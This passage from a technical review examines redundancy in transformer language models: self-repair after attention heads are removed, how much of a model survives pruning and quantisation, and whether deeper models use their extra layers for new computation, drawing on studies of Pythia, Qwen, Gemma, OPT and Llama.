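The three smaller models restored the whole deficit, and the three larger ones restored less than half of it. The share restored fell most between 1.4B and 2.8B and was the same at 6.9B and 12B, which looks more like a step than a steady decline. With only one trained model of each size, it is hard to know whether a second set would show the same step.

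The harm is also small compared with the intact margin, which is about 4.3 in the 12B model. That model chooses the correct name on nearly every prompt, and reducing the margin by 0.58 would not change its answer on an average prompt.

The share restored also depends on the amount of damage. When Gupta and colleagues removed the top ten retrieval heads from every model, the deficits ranged from about 1.3 to 3.7. In this test, the 410M model restored about 80% of its deficit and the 12B model about 29%.

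### Less suppression to release

Larger models had less suppression to release. Gupta and colleagues use "standing suppression" for the amount that copy-suppression heads subtract from the margin in an intact model. It was about 1.1 in the 410M model, or about 25% of the margin's final value, but only 0.2 in the 12B model, or about 5%.

They suggest that larger models need less correction. To see how the prediction develops, they applied the model's final step to the residual stream after each layer. In the four smaller models, the margin rose above its final value and then fell back. In the 6.9B and 12B models, it was highest at the end. During training, this overshoot and standing suppression tended to develop together, which fits the idea but doesn't show that one causes the other. The overshoot disappears when the correct name is compared with the average of all other tokens instead of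 with the other name.

Standing suppression explains most of the difference in repair between the smallest and largest models. In the test with deficits of about 0.8, the 410M model restored 0.594 more than the 12B model, and release accounts for 0.507 of that. The backup response was 20% of the deficit in the 410M model and 17% in the 12B model, so by this measure the largest model had only slightly less backup capacity.

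Gupta and colleagues present a much sharper contrast. They consider only the response of attention heads and divide it by the deficit that remains after release, which gives about 80% at 410M and 9% at 12B. But release left only 0.214 to repair in the 410M model, compared with 0.775 in the 12B model. The experiment does not show whether backup heads respond to what is still missing, in which case the 80% is the better guide, or to the original loss, in which case the 20% is better.

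The mid-sized models provide clearer evidence that backup declines with size. Release was close to zero at 1B and 1.4B, so these models recovered almost entirely through backup. At 1.4B, 0.753 remained after release, and attention heads restored 0.754. At 2.8B, 0.721 remained, and they restored only 0.093.

The split between release and backup depends on which heads count as copy-suppression heads. Gupta and colleagues used two such heads in every model. If larger models spread suppression over more heads, some of their release would appear in the table as backup, but the total repair would stay the same.

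### More backup heads, but little net effect

Backup heads can reduce harm considerably even when the net response of all attention heads is small. For each model, Gupta and colleagues found the smallest set of heads that supplied 90% of the positive attention response. This set contained 1 head in the 1B model and 34 in the 12B model. They then removed the retrieval heads again while holding the backup heads at their normal output, so that the backup heads could not respond. In the 12B model, this raised the harm by 0.30, although the net response of all attention heads had been only 0.07.

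Gupta and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that when a response involves many heads, opposing changes may partly cancel out. Another possibility is that some later heads work less well because they relied on the output of the removed heads, an effect that Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

There is some evidence of breakage. Holding the backup and copy-suppression heads at their normal output raised the harm to 1.77 at 2.8B and 1.02 at 12B, well above the deficits of 0.89 and 0.85. Since these heads could not respond, changes elsewhere in the network must have added to the damage. A weak net response in a large model may therefore partly reflect heads that depend on one another, not only a shortage of backups.

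The increase from 1 backup head to 34 also exaggerates the effect of size. In the standard Pythia designs, the 1B model has only 128 heads, fewer than the 410M model's 384, while the 12B model has 1,440. By the same definition, 9 of the 410M model's heads (2.3%) and 34 of the 12B model's (2.4%) were backup heads, so the share hardly changed between these two models.

Finding backup heads requires removing the heads they back up. Gong and colleagues proved that tests of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an idle head.

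Further tests suggest that the growth in a backup's effect, which conditional co-ablation measures, is not just a general reaction to damage. Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads from GPT-2 small, matched to the primary heads for depth and damage. The known backups then ranked slightly lower than other heads on average. When they removed the real primary heads but held the known backups at their normal output, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups had been limiting the damage.

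The method was also applied to eight models from six other architecture families, using heads that continue repeated sequences. The heads it selected explained more of each model's response to damage than randomly chosen heads did. These tests show that the method works beyond GPT-2, but they were not designed to compare model sizes.

### OPT, quantisation and pruning

Gupta and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on OPT, a family of language models from Meta. At a deficit of 0.5, the part of the deficit left after release grew with model size across four models from 125M to 6.7B parameters. In the largest model, it was slightly more than the original deficit because suppression became stronger instead of weaker. This comparison covers only release, so it does not show whether total repair also fell.

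A test of quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, does cover total repair. Gupta and colleagues rounded only the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits. The heads still worked, but less accurately. In Pythia, harm as a share of the deficit rose from 0.55 at 410M parameters to 0.91 at 12B, with some variation in between. In OPT, it rose from 0.41 at 125M to 0.98 at 6.7B.

The direction matches the results for removed heads, but the amounts differ. The 410M model recovered 45% of the deficit from quantisation, but all of a similar deficit from removing heads. The comparison is also imperfect because the 1.4B and 2.8B models did not reach the intended deficit of 0.5.

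Pruning gave a less consistent result. Gupta and colleagues switched off half of all heads, sparing those that suppress copying. They searched up to 200,000 random selections for three "unlucky" ones that removed as many of the top ten retrieval heads as possible. Repair under these selections fell as models grew but remained positive, while under three ordinary random selections it varied around zero with no steady trend. Random pruning can remove the backups along with the heads they would replace, so it is a less direct test of self-repair.

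All of these tests use a single task, with prompts drawn from 30 templates. Performance on this task depends mostly on a small group of heads. Skills that depend on more components, or on feed-forward blocks, might show a different trend.

### A comparison with a much smaller model

*Start Making Sense(s)*, the study of ambiguous words, includes a smaller model, a Pythia with 14 million parameters. The researchers disabled heads that attend to the clarifying word, such as "marinated" in "marinated lamb", by making them spread their attention evenly over the text.

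This reduced performance about 30 times as much in the 14M model as in the 410M model. But the larger model has 16 times as many heads, so if every head contributed equally, each would matter one-sixteenth as much. The overlap between heads that the researchers suggest would then need to explain only the remaining factor of about two, which other differences between the models could also explain.

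In the 410M model, disabling the selected heads did more harm than disabling control heads in the first 12 of 24 layers, but the difference had disappeared by the final layers. Either self-repair or later layers that never relied much on the selected heads would produce this pattern. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the heads' direct effects, which the study did not do.

### Potential and actual compensation

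Heads can become easier to replace while models repair themselves less, because CFS and self-repair concern different kinds of compensation:

| | CFS | Self-repair in Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is removed | One head | A group of retrieval heads |
| What compensates | One head in the same layer, tuned by an experimenter | Later components and normalisation, without tuning |
| What is measured | The whole output distribution | The margin between two names |
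| Trend with size | Rises in Qwen2.5 | Falls in Pythia |

CFS measures potential compensation. A large model may contain a head whose effect on the output is close to that of a removed one, but nothing in the model increases that head's contribution. Self-repair requires a later component that reacts to the change in the residual stream, and this reaction may be weak even when good substitutes exist.

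Both measures can also count the loss of an opposing effect as replacement. Gupta and colleagues could separate the two cases because they tracked whether each head raised or lowered the margin. Chen and colleagues' published scores do not separate them, so it is unclear how much of the rise in Qwen2.5 comes from heads that could replace one another.

The studies also have no model family in common. Qwen2.5 might show the same decline in self-repair as Pythia, or Pythia might not show the rise in CFS. Measuring CFS in the six Pythia models, using the retrieval heads Gupta and colleagues already identified, would show whether potential and actual compensation diverge as models get larger.

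## Can a larger share of a larger model be pruned?

In several model families, larger models can lose a larger share of their weights before performance collapses. But the largest Gemma 3 model collapses earlier than a Gemma 3 model less than half its size, and the pruning method can matter more than model size. Pruning is also a looser test of redundancy than checking whether components can replace one another.

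### What tolerance to pruning means

Voita and colleagues found that the attention heads left after pruning can take on new functions if training continues, so only pruning without further training tests the original model. Even then, a pruned model may perform well because the removed parts did little on the tested inputs or because other parts compensated for their removal, and performance alone doesn't show which.

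How much of a model can be pruned also depends on what researchers remove. Removing half of all individual weights can leave every head and layer in place, with fewer weights in each. A model that tolerates this has spare weights inside its components, but that is little evidence that one component can do another's work. Regularity in the weights is no better as evidence. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that weights predicted by a statistical method closely matched the real ones (an R² of 0.91), but replacing the real weights with them ruined the model's predictions.

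### Removing individual weights

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) cover the widest range of model sizes, in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*. They set the smallest weights in each model to zero, without retraining, and measured the loss on correct solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives the rise in loss in nats. A rise of 1 nat means the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

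| Model | Rise with 30% of weights removed | Rise with 50% removed | Smallest tested share that raised the loss by at least 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.49 | 4.72 | 40% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.24 | 3.60 | 40% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.00 | 1.31 | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.03 | 1.03 | 50% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.06 | 0.67 | 60% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 3.49 | 11.21 | 30% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.31 | 13.78 | 30% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.83 | 7.00 | 40% |
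| Gemma 3 12B | 0.68 | 17.10 | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.04 | 15.21 | 30% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.03 | 0.22 | 65% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 80% |

Tolerance to pruning rises with size in Qwen3 and OLMo 3. In Gemma 3 it rises up to 12B when measured at 30% pruning, then drops sharply at 27B. Tolerance differs even more between families than between sizes. Pruning 30% of the weights raises the loss by 4.04 nats in the 27B Gemma model and by 0.01 in the 32B OLMo model.

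A larger model still needs more weights, even though a larger share of them can be removed. When pruning has raised the loss by at least 1 nat, Qwen3 0.6B has about 0.4 billion weights left and Qwen3 14B has about 5.6 billion. That is about 16 times as many weights in a model 23 times as large. The number of weights left rises with model size while their share falls, as with separate roles in Qwen2.5.

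Some of the damage comes from removing the wrong weights. Cheng and colleagues also tried Wanda, which scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical strength of its input. Removing half the weights this way raised the maths loss of Gemma 3 4B by 0.48 instead of 7.00, and that of Qwen3 4B by 0.19 instead of 1.31. The comparison isn't exact, because Wanda left the matrices that convert tokens to vectors untouched, but most of the gap between the two model families disappeared. They didn't run Wanda on Gemma 3 27B, so that model's early collapse may be specific to removing the smallest weights.

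The result also depends on the task. Removing 30% of Qwen3 4B's weights left its maths loss unchanged but lowered its question-answering loss by 0.79. A lower loss did not necessarily mean better answers, though, because four pruned versions of OLMo 3 32B had lower question-answering loss without a higher share of exactly correct answers.

### A formula for performance after pruning

Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, fitted test scores after pruning with

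L = L0 · P0 · (1 − r)^a

Here L0 is the score before pruning, L is the score afterwards (higher is better), and r is the share removed. The exponent *a* controls how fast the score falls, and P0 accounts for an early drop that the power law doesn't capture. Meta's OPT-30B has an average score of 0.62 before pruning, a P0 of 0.99 and an exponent of 0.53. With 30% removed, the formula gives 0.62 × 0.99 × 0.7^0.53, or about 0.51, which is 82% of the original score.

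The same calculation for all the OPT models gives:

| Model | P0 | *a* | Score kept with 30% removed | Score kept with 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.70 | 0.26 | 64% | 55% |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.83 | 0.30 | 75% | 63% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.74 | 0.19 | 69% | 62% |
| OPT-13B | 0.86 | 0.37 | 75% | 61% |
| OPT-30B | 0.99 | 0.53 | 82% | 61% |

Sengupta and colleagues write in their results that larger models tolerate pruning better, and in their conclusion that sensitivity to pruning increases with scale. Both statements fit these numbers, because the largest model keeps the largest share of its performance under light pruning but loses performance faster as more is removed. According to the formula, OPT-2.7B keeps a larger share of its performance than OPT-30B beyond about 54% pruning.

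I wouldn't put much weight on that crossing. Most of the tests are multiple choice, so a collapsed model still scores by guessing. If guessing earns 25%, a model that falls from 50% to that level keeps half its score, while one that falls from 75% keeps only a third, though both have lost everything the test measures. The standard errors are also large enough to make differences of a few points unreliable.

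In Llama 2, by contrast, the larger model loses more of its score when pruned. With 30% of the model removed, the fitted constants imply that the 7B model keeps 73% of its score and the 13B model keeps 64%.

These fits pool three kinds of pruning, and the kind matters more than model size. The separate fits for each method predict that a model with half its parameters removed keeps 88% of its score when individual weights are pruned, 63% when its vectors and matrices are narrowed, and 49% when layers are merged. The last figure is the least reliable because the formula explains only about a fifth of the variation for merged layers. Removing individual weights does less damage than removing whole parts, as one would expect if much of the redundancy lies inside components.

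### Heads, feed-forward blocks and layers

Attention layers are much easier to remove than feed-forward layers. In *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the attention layers of Llama 3 70B, and performance fell by 1.8%. Dropping feed-forward layers caused catastrophic damage. Attention usually holds about a third of a transformer's parameters, so removing half the attention layers removed at most about a sixth of the total.

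He and colleagues attribute this tolerance to sparse attention patterns, token vectors that have become too alike, and attention outputs that are small relative to the residual stream. They found the same redundancy in models with random weights, where no layer has learned a function for another to back up. Attention layers are therefore removable at least partly because they change the residual stream very little. This is consistent with the finding that a large share of heads in Llama 3.1 70B attend mostly to the first token. That share grew with model size, so attention might be easier to prune in larger models, but a removal test across Llama models of different sizes would be needed to confirm this.

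Deleting layers one at a time can be a misleading guide to how many a model can lose. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a test that did this without retraining. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer barely changed perplexity. As with the heads that Michel and colleagues removed in 2019, this doesn't mean that all of these layers could be removed together.

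The parts that can be removed also vary with the input. *ElastiFormer* (2024) reports that as more randomly chosen heads or feed-forward layers were removed from Gemma 2 2B, the damage grew differently on mathematics and programming problems.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Spare experts would be an obvious form of redundancy. Sengupta and colleagues tested one such model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, but removed whole layers along with their experts. According to their fit, the model keeps about 75% of its average score with 30% removed, which is within the range of the ordinary models. Because they tested only one such model and never removed experts separately, their results can't show whether larger models have more spare experts.

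### Recovery after pruning

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *P2 Law*, studied what further training restores. They pruned six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained them on another 0.5 or 1 billion tokens, and fitted the loss with

L = L0 + (1/ρ)^γ · (1/N0)^δ · (N_C/N0^α + D_C/D^β + E)

In this formula, L0 is the loss before pruning, N0 is the original number of parameters, ρ is the share pruned, and D is the number of tokens in recovery training. The other letters are fitted constants. The expression in the final brackets has the same form as the scaling law for ordinary training, so the formula models recovery as a kind of second, smaller training run.

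Loss fell faster in smaller models during recovery from pruning. With two of every four neighbouring weights set to zero, the loss curve for the 8B Llama model was much flatter than those for the 1B and 3B models. The larger model may relearn more slowly, or pruning may have damaged it less and left less to recover. Because either would flatten the curve, the speed of recovery is a poor measure of how redundant the model was before pruning.

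When layers were removed, the formula explained 97% to 98% of the variation in loss in both families. When models were narrowed, it explained 99% in Qwen2.5, but in Llama 3 it did worse than predicting the average loss every time.

### Quantisation and longer training

Quantisation lowers the precision of a model's weights without removing any, so it tests how much precision the model can spare. Cheng and colleagues found almost no damage at 8 or 6 bits. At 4 bits, larger models generally did better. The maths loss rose by 1.99 nats in Gemma 3 270M and 0.33 in Gemma 3 27B, and by 0.56 in Qwen3 0.6B and 0.09 in Qwen3 14B. At 3 bits, size gave little protection, and the loss rose by more than 8 nats in every Qwen3 and Gemma 3 model.

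The 4-bit result does not necessarily contradict that of Gupta and colleagues, who rounded the weights of retrieval heads to 4 bits and found that larger models compensated for less of the loss. They compared models at similar amounts of initial damage, and a larger model can be damaged less by rounding but still compensate less well for the damage that occurs.

Released models differ in how much they were trained as well as in size. A small model trained on a lot of text may use its weights more fully than a large one trained briefly. Ouyang and colleagues state a version of this idea in the title of a 2025 paper, *Low-bit quantization favors undertrained LLMs*, which Cheng and colleagues cite.

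The Pythia models allow a partial test because their developers released checkpoints from many stages of training. Cheng and colleagues fitted the damage from pruning using model size, training tokens and the loss before pruning. According to the fit, with 30% of weights removed and the other inputs held equal:

- about four times as many parameters adds 0.32 nats to the rise in maths loss;
- about twice as many training tokens adds 0.25 nats;
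- a starting loss that is 0.1 nats lower reduces the rise by 0.23 nats.

Larger and longer-trained models also start with lower losses, which works in the opposite direction. Quadrupling the parameters makes a model more tolerant of pruning overall if it lowers the starting loss by more than about 0.14 nats. For doubling the tokens, the threshold is about 0.11. The scaling formula from earlier suggests that quadrupling a small Pythia model's parameters lowers its loss on general text by 0.20 to 0.26, while doubling its tokens lowers it by only 0.04 to 0.07. If maths losses fell by similar amounts, larger models would tolerate more pruning and longer-trained ones less.

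That calculation is rough. The three inputs are correlated, so their effects are hard to separate, and the researchers report a clear effect only for the starting loss. For Pythia models larger than those in the fit, a curve that ignored size and training predicted the damage better. The results for quantisation were broadly similar, with information about size and training failing to improve predictions for new checkpoints.

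### A few components per prediction

Another way to measure how much of a model is needed is to count the components behind a single prediction. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) counted very small components, each a single unit of a feed-forward block or a single number in an attention head's output. He trained a model with the same design as GPT-2 small, which has 46,080 of these components. In a typical confident prediction, 53 of them accounted for 90% of the predicted token's logit.

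The count is so low because Oskin lets positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose two components add 5 and 4 to a logit, a thousand others add 0.01 each, and another thousand subtract 0.01 each. The net total is 9, and the two large components supply all of it. But if we ignore the signs, the total is 29, and reaching 90% of that takes 1,712 components. In the trained model, ignoring the signs raised the count from 53 to 23,971.

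Removing components gave smaller numbers. In cases where removing the top contributors changed the prediction, it typically took 13 of them. A typical set of 8 components could produce the same token with every other component at that position in the text switched off.

The figure of 53 applies only to this model, and it ranged from 45 to 107 across training runs that differed only in random seed and data order. In a similar test on pairs of competing tokens, the count was 74 for this model, 80 for the original GPT-2, 146 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 250 for Gemma 3 1B. In twelve other models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, the sets that could produce a token on their own contained 2 to 16 components, with the largest models at the low end.

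Oskin also traced back through the layers to find the components that feed into the 53, directly or indirectly. This gave 736 components, or 1.6% of the model. In the twelve other models the share was between 1% and 3% and did not grow with size. Because the share is roughly constant, a prediction in a larger model draws on more components by this wider count.

Different predictions use different components, so the 97% to 99% that one prediction leaves out is not necessarily redundant. Over 1.5 million predictions, the method counted 85.9% of the components as used in at least one prediction, and 57.2% in twenty or more. The remaining 14% may also be in use, because the method doesn't count components that act only by changing what later ones do. Someone pruning the model for general use would have to keep the components needed across all of these predictions, not just those needed for one.

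Oskin switched off components at only one position. The whole model still processed the rest of the text, and attention heads could still retrieve the results, so the sets of 8 are not small models in their own right.

The variation among these sets is better evidence of redundancy. When Oskin repeated the search from a random starting point, it usually found another set that worked. The two sets typically shared about 31% of their combined members, and in a fifth of cases they shared none. The model can often reach the same token using different sets of components. Removing the top contributors also lowered the token's logit by only 42% to 50% of what they had contributed, because the remaining components made up the rest.

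## Do deeper models use their extra layers for new computation?

Each layer can build on what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, whereas heads in the same layer run in parallel. A deeper model could therefore carry out longer chains of steps, such as finding one fact and using it to look up another, or it could do the same work as a shallower model in smaller steps. Most tests so far point to smaller steps, but some of them use measures that make layers look alike in any model with a residual stream.

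In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared 132 open models and found that deeper ones tended to score higher on benchmarks, even after accounting for width. They then examined what individual layers do, because depth could improve scores whether or not the extra layers perform new computation.

### Skipping a layer

Csordás and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and ten school mathematics problems. They chose mathematics because earlier studies had found that disturbing a model's layers does the most harm there. They ran each problem normally and then again with one layer skipped, so that the residual stream passed that layer unchanged. For every later layer *l*, they measured how much its contribution changed:

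change = ‖*u_l* − *v_l*‖ / ‖*u_l*‖

Here *u_l* is what the layer adds to the stream in the intact model, *v_l* is what it adds after the skip, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. If a layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) after the skip, the difference is (0, 3), so the change is 3/5, or 0.6. The output of a layer that builds on the skipped layer's result should change a lot.

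Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what the layers after it computed. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on the layers after it, but affected the model's predictions about as much. The layers in the second half therefore seem to contribute to the prediction largely independently of one another.

In another version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the top. Some decline with depth is unavoidable, because a layer can influence later tokens only through attention in the layers above it. But a layer just past the middle of this model has about 40 layers above it, so having too few layers above can't explain why the effect nearly disappears there.

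Two other measurements changed at about the same point. The cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the stream it joins was negative through much of the first half and turned positive near the middle. A negative value means that the layer removes some of what is already in the stream, and a positive value means that it strengthens what is there. The logit lens applies the model's final step to the stream after each layer to get a provisional prediction, and this prediction also began to approach the final one near the middle.

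If the model used its depth to chain steps, it should rely more on later layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average position of the layers weighted by their effect on later tokens. In a three-layer model with effects of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.7. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine.

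They also tested how many layers the model needed a token for by replacing that token's vector with an uninformative average at one layer at a time. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the model and had little effect after that. If the model worked through the problem in order, it would need the numbers used in the last steps until later layers than those used in the first steps.

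The pattern was similar in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, but weaker in the Qwen3 models. In Qwen3 32B, the early layers made little use of one another's results from earlier tokens, and the model began to combine those results only around layer 40. Large transformers therefore don't always split into a building half and a refining half.

### Mapping a shallow model onto a deep one

These tests show how one model uses its layers, but not whether a deeper model does anything that a shallower one doesn't. To test this, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 possible pairs of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's. A linear map computes every number in one vector as a weighted sum of the numbers in another.

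Layers of the 28-layer and 48-layer models matched best at the same relative depth, so the middle of one corresponded to the middle of the other. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more likely a stretched-out version of the smaller one. If the larger model first did everything the smaller one does and then something new, its early layers would correspond to the whole of the smaller model, and its later layers would be hard to predict.

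That conclusion is based on a single pair of models, because fitting the maps took 80 days of computing on one graphics processor. Both models also start from the same tokens and finish by predicting the next one, so the match at the first and last layers is unsurprising and only the match in the middle is informative.

The smaller model's best-matching layer can also be a poor match. If the larger model computes something new halfway through, the middle of the smaller model could still be the best predictor of that layer, and the new result would be in the part that the map fails to predict. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the two models pass through similar stages at a similar relative pace, but weaker evidence that the larger one computes nothing new.

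### Effective depth at different sizes

The layer at which a model passes from building new features to refining its prediction is its effective depth. Hu and colleagues estimated it for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They located the transition in three ways:

- the cosine measure uses the layer where the similarity between contributions and stream turns from negative to positive;
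- the KL measure uses the layer where the divergence between the provisional and final predictions falls below half its maximum;
- the overlap measure uses the layer where the five likeliest tokens in the two predictions first overlap by more than 30%.

The table shows the number of layers up to the transition according to each measure. It covers the instruction-tuned models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion.

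| Model | Total layers | Cosine measure | KL measure | Overlap measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 17 (61%) | 22 (79%) | 24 (86%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 18 (64%) | 26 (93%) | 27 (96%) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 28 (58%) | 41 (85%) | 46 (96%) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 44 (69%) | 61 (95%) | 62 (97%) |

By the cosine measure, the number of layers up to the transition grows from 17 to 44, but their share of all layers stays between 58% and 69%. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models use their layers in the same pattern and have more layers that only refine the prediction.

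The results support a stable share better than a growing number of refining layers. The 32B model has 16 more layers than the 14B model, but by the cosine measure both have 20 layers after the transition, so all 16 extra layers come before it. On two sets of mathematics problems, 13 or 14 of the 16 do. By the overlap measure, models of every size have only one to four layers after the transition. The evidence for a stable share is also limited, because the four models have only three different depths.

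Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one 28-layer model trained to reason at length, the KL measure placed the transition after 2 layers on school mathematics, but after 21 on HellaSwag and 25 on competition mathematics. A different threshold would also move the transition.

Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning had about the same effective depth as the models they came from. Competition problems moved the transition by at most a few layers in most models. Such training therefore seems to improve reasoning by making the text longer, not by making fuller use of the layers for each token. Each new token gives the model another pass through its layers, in which it can use the steps it has already written.

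### Why a running sum makes layers look alike

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use the same term for a different quantity, residual-state effective depth or D_eff. It estimates how many distinguishable states the residual stream passes through. They recorded the stream after every layer for 10,000 passages of text and compared the layers in pairs. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two layers arrange the passages in the same way relative to one another. For a model with L layers,

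D_eff = L / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − *k*/L) ρ(*k*)]

where ρ(*k*) is the average similarity between layers that are *k* apart, and the sum runs from *k* = 1 to L − 1. This is the same as 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, with each layer also paired with itself. D_eff would be L if all the states were unrelated and 1 if they were all the same.

However, the states of a residual stream can't be unrelated, because each contains everything that earlier layers added. Suppose that every layer adds an update of the same size, unrelated to all the others, and ignore the initial token vector. The stream after two layers then shares one of its two updates with the stream after one layer, so their similarity is 1/2. A three-layer model would have these similarities:

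| Stream after | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Layer 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Layer 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The nine entries average 2/3, which makes D_eff 1.5. With L layers, the average is (L + 1)/2L, so

D_eff = 2L/(L + 1)

This is 1.94 for 32 layers and 1.97 for 64, and it never reaches 2. Even if each of a model's 32 layers added something completely different, its residual stream would still appear to pass through fewer than two distinct states.

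Gahtan and colleagues used this value as a reference for sixteen language models. Fifteen fell below it:

| Family | Parameters | D_eff | Gap from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 1.4B | 1.23 to 1.46 | 23% to 28% below |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 13B | 1.12 to 1.18 | 40% to 41% below |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B to 27B | 1.08 to 1.34 | 32% to 44% below |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 1.47 | 24% below |
| Mistral | 7B | 1.54 | 21% below |
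| Gemma 3 | 12B | 2.30 | 18% above |

The gap depends more on model family than on size. It hardly changes in OLMo 2 as the model grows thirteenfold, but among the 32-layer models it ranges from 21% in Mistral 7B to 44% in Qwen3.5 4B. Size may still matter within some families, since the gap in Qwen3.5 narrows from 41% at 9B to 32% at 27B. Gemma's score seems to come from unusually long vectors at the first token. When Gahtan and colleagues rescaled every token's vector to the same length, all sixteen models fell below the reference.

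The gap comes mostly from correlated updates: different layers tend to make similar changes. Unequal update sizes and the initial token vector do not explain it. The correlation is some evidence of redundancy between layers, but similar layers are not necessarily replaceable, as the tests on heads showed.

Gahtan and colleagues do not call the layers unused, for several reasons. Most of the gap between D_eff and the number of layers comes from the running sum. Models with random weights score in the same low range, so a low score doesn't require learned redundancy. Their figures imply that training raised D_eff from about 1.1 to 1.5 in Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it from about 1.5 to 1.1 in Qwen3.5 2B. The similarity score also ignores rotations of the stream, so a layer could rearrange information for later layers without the score counting the result as a new state.

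The running sum also affects the skipping tests. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that a sum of L unrelated vectors of length 1 has a typical length of √L. If each layer added such a vector, the 17th layer's would be a quarter as long as the existing stream, and the 65th layer's an eighth as long. Skipping a later layer should therefore disturb other layers less, whatever it computes.

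But this decline would be gradual, and unrelated updates would have a cosine similarity of about zero with the stream at every layer. Csordás and colleagues found a sharp drop near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B and a change in the sign of the similarity. The running sum explains neither, so these findings are stronger evidence for a transition than the small size of late contributions alone.

### The curse of depth

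Most current language models normalise the residual stream before passing it to each attention or feed-forward block, but don't normalise the sum after adding the block's output back to the stream. As the sum grows, a late layer has to produce a larger output to make the same relative change. Sun and colleagues (2025) named the resulting weakness of late layers the "curse of depth", according to *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026).

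Muhtar and colleagues trained models that differed only in depth, tuning the learning rate for each model. They then replaced each layer with the linear function that best approximated it and called the layer effective if this raised the loss by more than 10%.

| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 13.65 |
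| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 13.47 |

The 12-layer model had 12 effective layers and the 32-layer model had only 18, so the share of layers that were effective fell from 100% to 56%. These counts are approximate, because elsewhere in the paper the share for the 12-layer model is 75%. Even starting from 75%, the number of effective layers rises while their share falls, whereas Hu and colleagues found a roughly stable share.

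However, 10% is a very high threshold. In the 32-layer model it corresponds to a rise in loss of about 0.26, while the entire improvement from adding 20 layers was 0.018. The layers below the threshold could easily account for that improvement. A layer that a linear function can approximate may also be necessary, for example because it moves information to where later layers can use it.

The improvement is small. The scaling formula from earlier predicts a drop in loss of about 0.10 for the same growth in parameters, though it comes from models trained on different text. Loss still fell at every step. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) attributes such drops in other models to averaging over similar layers.

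One proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalised input at layer *l* by √*l* to limit the growth of the stream. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tested it in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*. It changed the loss only slightly, lowering it from 2.18 to 2.16 in the smaller model and raising it from 1.96 to 1.97 in the larger. With the scaling, both models reached their final accuracy on a reasoning task at an earlier layer than the ordinary models did, the opposite of the intended effect.

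*LayerRoPE* (2026) compares normalisation methods in models with up to 512 layers, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method and depth. With LayerNorm Scaling, loss rose beyond 96 layers. With the ordinary method, loss fell up to 256 layers but was higher at 512. LayerRoPE, which widens the residual stream instead of damping it, had the lowest loss at every depth. This is evidence that LayerRoPE performs better at equal depth, but the comparison does not measure what the added layers compute.

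Muhtar and colleagues argue that sparsity, in the broad sense of letting fewer parts interact, also limits the growth of the stream. Their examples include stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), longer training texts, heads that share keys and values, and mixture-of-experts layers. A 32-layer model that combined several of these used its layers more effectively and scored 4.6 points higher on benchmarks than an ordinary 32-layer model. Each change can affect performance in other ways, so the gain may not come from better use of depth.

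### Growing a model during training

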